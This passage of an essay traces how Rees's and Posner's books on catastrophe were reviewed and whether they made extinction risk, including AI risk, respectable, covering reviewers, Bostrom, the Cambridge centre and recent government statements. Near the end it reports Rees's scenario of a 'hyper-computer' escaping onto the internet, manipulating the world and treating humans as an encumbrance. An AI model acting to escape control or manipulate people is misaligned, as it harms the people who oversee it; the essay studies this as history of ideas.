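Posner's method is exact only if *a* is 1. In the AI illustration, spending $1 million a year would then be right for a yearly probability of 1 in 600 million. If *a* were 0.1 because researchers had little idea how to make machines safe, the same spending would be right for a probability of 1 in 60 million. A tenfold difference matters little for asteroids, where the gap is a factor of thousands. In 2004, nobody knew what *a* was for AI, or whether the available research would help at all.

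Parson also found no good reason to value lives a hundred times less when the risk is tiny. Studies had not measured such small risks because the sums involved would be only a few dollars, which is not evidence for a lower value. People also don't always ignore small risks, and tend to overestimate those that are unfamiliar or that they dread. Parson noted that restoring the usual value would strengthen Posner's conclusions, since Posner already wanted more protection. It would also change the collider result again. At $5 million per life, extinction costs $60 quadrillion, and even CERN's bound gives an expected loss of about $1 billion over ten years, which exceeds the $400 million benefit.

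Posner was also inconsistent about the size of the disaster. For bioterrorism, he assumed an attack that killed 100 million Americans, valued each life at $7 million, and raised the total to $1 quadrillion to include other harm. That is more than his figure for the death of everyone on Earth. For global warming, he assumed a permanent loss of 20 percent of economic output, which Parson thought hardly counted as a catastrophe by Posner's own standards. When Posner discussed what governments should do about terrorism, he dropped the calculations and argued from his own sense of how to balance security against liberty.

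Parson nevertheless accepted most of the book's broader case. He agreed that the dangers are real, get too little attention and call for more government action. He would tolerate the inverse method as a rough check when two numbers are very far apart. He also expected science to create more dangers on this scale and thought people urgently needed guidance on how to think about them. AI would fit that description, although Parson did not say so.

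### Acting on an unknown risk

Fischhoff asked in Issues in Science and Technology how anyone can know that society is doing too little about some risks and too much about others if nobody knows how big the risks are. He thought this was the weakest point in the argument and that Posner passed over it too quickly.

Posner can work out how much to spend on the asteroid risk, because craters and telescopes give a reasonable estimate of how often asteroids strike. He has a partial answer for harder cases, which he calls the tolerable windows approach. Even when nobody can find the best amount to spend, it may be possible to rule out amounts that are obviously far too small or far too large. But this still requires some limits on the probability of the catastrophe, and nobody had those for AI.

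Fischhoff did see value in considering many unlikely disasters together. He pointed out that only about one car trip in five million ends in a fatal accident, yet about one American in 100 dies in traffic. In the same way, several small risks of catastrophe could add up to a large one. This is a reason to include AI in the total even if its probability is a guess, because leaving it out treats that probability as zero.

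### McCluskey's complaint

Peter McCluskey, an investor and blogger, reviewed Posner's book in January 2005. He thought Posner argued his main point very well, but was disappointed that Posner gave AI so little attention. He guessed that Posner had little to say about AI because it was more of an engineering problem, which better laws were unlikely to solve.

This may be part of the explanation, but Posner also wrote at length about asteroids and strangelets. Law and economics offer no way to deflect an asteroid or determine a strangelet's charge, but he could recommend that a government buy telescopes or stop paying for a collider. In 2004 governments had no comparable decision to make about superintelligence. Posner's belief that it was several generations away is the simpler explanation, and the one his text supports.

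### Posner's proposed institutions

Posner proposed several new institutions, though Stone notes that he offered them for discussion, not immediate action. A review quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of catastrophe* (2004) mentions an international environmental agency, which would have had nothing to do with AI, and a federal board that could forbid research posing an "undue risk" to human survival. The reviewer thought few of the proposals had a realistic chance in America.

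The board could in principle have covered AI, but it would have had difficulty knowing what to forbid. A collider is a single expensive machine that the government pays for and can switch off. But AI research was spread across many universities and companies, and no individual project in 2004 looked capable of ending the world.

Posner also wanted a science court, in which judges with scientific training would question neutral experts around a table, without a jury. The court could have considered AI only if somebody brought a case. McCluskey feared that such a court would favour researchers' interests. Another of Posner's proposals would have required law students to become proficient in a natural science, which would not necessarily have taught them anything about computers.

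Posner's proposal that best suited AI was a "Center for Catastrophic-Risk Assessment and Response", which the Complete Review mentions in its review of the book. His policy of waiting to learn more would require someone to follow a distant danger and revise the assessment as the technology improved, and a centre responsible for catastrophic risks in general could have done this. McCluskey thought the proposal came closest to correcting the bad incentives that had prevented preparation, because the centre would need to convince people of the risks to justify its existence. The same incentive could also lead it to exaggerate them.

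## Did the books make extinction risk respectable?

Jonathan Wiener (2005), a law professor at Duke University, wrote in the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management* that Posner and the biologist Jared Diamond "may make it respectable to discuss disaster". He was reviewing Posner's *Catastrophe* together with Diamond's *Collapse*, a history of societies that ruined themselves by using up their forests and other resources, so his prediction covers much more than extinction. It also leaves out Rees, whom Wiener mentions only in a list of people who had surveyed ways the world might end.

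According to the publisher's description of Posner's book on the Labyrinth Books site, the dangers already worried "reputable scientists" but not the public or the nation's policymakers. That was a fair description for asteroids and engineered smallpox, but much less so for AI, which few computer scientists in 2004 discussed as a threat to humanity.

### The authors' names

The Guardian, The Economist, the New York Times and the Washington Post were among the publications that reviewed Rees's book. The Complete Review's page on Posner's book lists reviews in New Scientist, the New York Review of Books, the New York Times and the Washington Post. This coverage is weak evidence that the books made extinction risk respectable, because editors rarely ignore a new book by an Astronomer Royal or a famous judge. Reviews that discuss the effect of the author's name are more useful evidence.

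The philosopher A. C. Grayling began *Apocalypse Now*, his Literary Review piece on *Our Final Century*, by telling readers that the book's "provenance" mattered, and that it was the work of a distinguished and well-informed scientist, not another diatribe about the end being nigh. The novelist J. G. Ballard, in a Daily Telegraph review quoted on the publisher's page for the book, thought something must be amiss if "a scientist so distinguished as Rees should air these fierce anxieties". Ballard had written science fiction about the collapse of civilisation, and Rees later rated science fiction writers above scientists as forecasters.

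The reviewer in Universe Today's *Book Review* remarked on how many books about the end of the world arrived for review, and found it strange to hear such a warning from a scientist as prominent as Rees. His reputation was a reason to take this book more seriously than the others.

*Worst-Case Scenarios*, Graham Allison's 2005 review of Posner for the Washington Post, was more critical than the excerpt on the bookshop Powell's page suggests. Powell's quotes his praise for Posner's summary of dystopias that "serious scientists judge to be possible". The Complete Review quotes a passage in which Allison calls Posner's assumptions "heroic but arbitrary" and finds his conclusions unpersuasive.

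Wiener had the best explanation of how an author's reputation could help make extinction risk respectable. Posner was a founder of law and economics, a field that had often supplied arguments against government regulation. When he used cost-benefit analysis to argue for more regulation, readers could not attribute his position to his politics. Wiener compared him to Stephen Breyer, a moderate-to-liberal judge whose 1993 book was about reducing the costs of regulating risk.

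Posner's book could make extinction risk more respectable only if readers believed that the evidence had pushed him to write it. But Parson described haste, breadth and a fondness for provocation as Posner's usual way of working. Because he wrote provocative books on many subjects, his decision to write one about extinction is weaker evidence that the risk is serious. The Harvard Crimson reported that Posner ranked 70th on his own list of the most frequently cited living public intellectuals.

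Posner's reputation did help with climate change. *Cost-benefit has its limits* (2005), a Center for Effective Government post recommending a review by the law professor Lisa Heinzerling, highlighted his rejection of industry-funded climate sceptics and his call for immediate action on cleaner technology. The post also lists the four dangers he analysed in detail, and AI is not one of them.

Other reviewers were less impressed. In The New York Review of Books, the anthropologist Clifford Geertz compared Posner's book to a lawyer's brief, in which a new argument replaces each one that fails, and called its invented probabilities "madcap burlesque". He found it hard to deny that the modern way of life was unsustainable, but doubted that "sci-fi scenarios" helped anyone to deal with calamities that had already happened, such as Chernobyl, AIDS and the Rwandan genocide. Tickell thought that Rees's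 book deserved the attention it was getting, but expected many readers to be sceptical, because people had been predicting the apocalypse since biblical times and it had never come.

Geertz began his review with the tsunami that killed perhaps a quarter of a million people in southern Asia in December 2004, a few weeks after Posner's book came out. He thought it had focused people's minds, though perhaps only briefly. Some of the interest in Posner's book in early 2005 may therefore have been due to the tsunami.

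### How many reviewers mentioned AI

Very little of this attention went to AI. Of six reviews of Rees's book, in The Independent, The Spectator, Times Higher Education, Issues in Science and Technology, New York Press and Universe Today, four do not mention intelligent machines. The other two mention them once each. Turney includes "super-intelligent robots" in a list of threats before turning to biotechnology, and Park, in Issues in Science and Technology, names superintelligent computers before turning to grey goo and particle accelerators.

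The reviewer in New York Press's *Smile!* was fascinated by Rees's chapters on "threats once reserved for sci-fi", meaning nanotechnology and accelerators rather than AI. King found the grey goo scenario lurid but "apparently not altogether far-fetched". Rees had persuaded these reviewers to consider very strange dangers, so strangeness alone does not explain why they passed over AI. He had also written much less about AI than about those dangers.

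Posner's reviewers mentioned AI more often, probably because his sentence about robots killing people or putting them in zoos was quotable. Six of nine reviews mention it; Wiener's, the Complete Review's and Fischhoff's in Issues in Science and Technology do not. Most of the six mention it only briefly. Slate's reviewer, Jeffrey Rosen, quoted the sentence and never returned to it, Geertz included "run-amok robots" in a list, and Parson mentioned superintelligent machines in a parenthesis. Only Stone, who argued with Posner's comparisons, and McCluskey, in his blog review, discussed AI beyond a brief mention.

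Wiener came closest to the subject when he asked whether readers remembered "the Y2K computer disaster". Many people had feared that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because their software stored only the last two digits of the year. The disaster did not happen, but in 2005 it was the best-known example of a computer catastrophe.

Some of the attention Posner received also went to his views on terrorism. WBUR's *Preparing for Catastrophe* (2005), the introduction to a radio interview with him, lists a pandemic, an asteroid, a laboratory accident and an omnivorous nanomachine, but no robots. It does mention that Posner was open to using torture to root out terrorists. Three years after the September 11 attacks, that subject was more topical than machines that might be several generations away.

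### Bostrom and other later writers

Citations show whether scholars went on using the books after the first few months, the only period the reviews cover. In his list of three serious books and one major paper, Bostrom mentioned the authors' positions as well as their opinions, introducing Rees as president of Britain's Royal Society and Posner as "an eminent American legal scholar". He was writing for a general handbook on the philosophy of technology, where many readers would have been new to existential risk, and these descriptions showed them that eminent people took it seriously.

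Bostrom also wrote that Rees put humanity's odds of surviving the century at no better than 50 percent. Rees had given those odds for the survival of civilisation, and he thought extinction unlikely. His reputation therefore supported a far more frightening claim than he had made.

Bostrom used Rees's and Posner's books to show that extinction was a serious subject, but he cited neither when he turned to superintelligent machines. He cited an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, on the danger of such machines. He cited Vinge and an earlier paper of his own for the claim that superintelligence would probably follow soon after human-level AI.

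Yudkowsky's essay appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković for Oxford University Press, which had also published Posner's book. Rees wrote the foreword and Posner contributed a chapter on public policy. This is the clearest case in which their standing helped make AI risk respectable. Yudkowsky had no university post or degree, but a leading academic press published his essay alongside a chapter by a famous judge and a foreword by the president of the Royal Society. Bostrom and Ćirković deserve at least as much of the credit, because they brought the contributors together.

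Posner's book also reached lawyers and economists. Cass Sunstein, his colleague at the University of Chicago, drew on it in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), which is mostly about climate change and terrorism. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman cited it in a 2009 paper on catastrophic climate change, where he included runaway computer systems in a short list of other dangers that might be comparably bad.

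### The Cambridge centre

Founding an institution is stronger evidence of influence than a citation, because an institution can pay people to work on a subject for years. In 2012 Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped to build Skype. CSER studies AI, engineered disease, climate change and other hazards, and its website includes Rees's 2003 book among its resources.

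The concern about AI that led to the centre came more from Tallinn than from Rees. In a New York Times essay in January 2013, Price traced the project to a taxi ride in Copenhagen in 2011, when Tallinn told him that in his pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Tallinn had become worried about AI through Yudkowsky's writing. Rees gave the centre a famous name and a long record of concern about other catastrophes, which would have made it easier for a university to accept.

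Posner founded nothing comparable, and the United States never set up the centre for catastrophic risks that he had proposed. His later books on disasters were about surprise attacks and the 2008 financial crisis.

### How Rees's view of AI changed

In 2004 Rees called the singularity "probably science fiction". But Rees (2015) wrote in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* that concern about AI was rising on the agenda, "and rightly". He thought the field, like biotechnology, already needed guidelines. He also described how a "hyper-computer" might develop a mind of its own, get into the internet and manipulate the rest of the world, perhaps treating humans as "an encumbrance". In his view, people disagreed mainly about how quickly machines would surpass human abilities, and the cautious expected it to take centuries.

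The same scenario appears in *A Christmas message from Martin Rees* (2015), an extract from a lecture at Oxford. By then, Rees was learning at least as much from the Oxford philosophers as they had learned from him. He connected the scenario with Bostrom's "scary and scholarly" book *Superintelligence* (2014), and he borrowed a question from the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit, who asked how much worse it would be to kill all of humanity than 90 percent of it. Only extinction would prevent trillions of future people from existing.

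Rees thought that machines would probably "gain dominance on Earth" eventually, because biological brains have limits on size and processing power that computers do not. He treated this more as a stage of evolution than as a catastrophe, and suggested that humans might have a special place in cosmic history for starting it. When he asked in the Oxford lecture what could destroy all life, he discussed particle accelerators, not AI. The dangers he expected within 10 or 15 years were mostly pandemics and the misuse of biotechnology and computer networks.

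In the lecture, Rees left open whether machines could be conscious. But in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, he argued that if robots could observe and interpret the world as well as people do, we would have no more reason to call them zombies than to call other people zombies.

Rees returned to these subjects in *On the Future* (2018). A Sunday Times interview about the book, quoted by CSER, grouped AI with cyber-attacks and new viruses as technologies that small groups could use to do harm worldwide. "The global village will have its village idiots," he told the newspaper. This was the argument of *Our Final Century* with AI added. New Statesman's reviewer called the 2003 book a "prelude" to the new one and described Rees's nightmare as an unhinged loner with a biological weapon. Rees had become more concerned about AI, but his main example of the danger was still biological.

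### Other causes of concern about AI

Leslie, Joy and Bostrom had all warned about AI before Rees or Posner published their books, and the Singularity Institute already existed. The institute's work and Bostrom's would probably have continued without the books.

The timing also counts against a large effect. In March 2022, nearly two decades after the books came out, the former Australian foreign minister Gareth Evans reviewed *What's the Worst That Could Happen?*, a book on existential risk, in Australian Book Review. He wrote that it was hard to alarm "anyone but a handful of aficionados" about AI's threat to human existence. He thought pandemics and global warming were starting to get a serious response because of Covid-19 and the increasingly obvious signs of warming. If Evans was right, it took a real disaster to get many policymakers to take seriously even the biological danger that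 Rees had stressed most.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had already introduced many researchers and technology executives to the argument that AI could cause human extinction. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, rapid progress in AI made that danger easier for other people to imagine.

Governments now discuss extinction risk openly. In November 2023, 28 countries, including Britain, the United States and China, warned in the Bletchley Declaration that the most advanced AI models could cause catastrophic harm. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, published a statement titled *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, which called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. The same month, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global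 AI governance face?*, an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.
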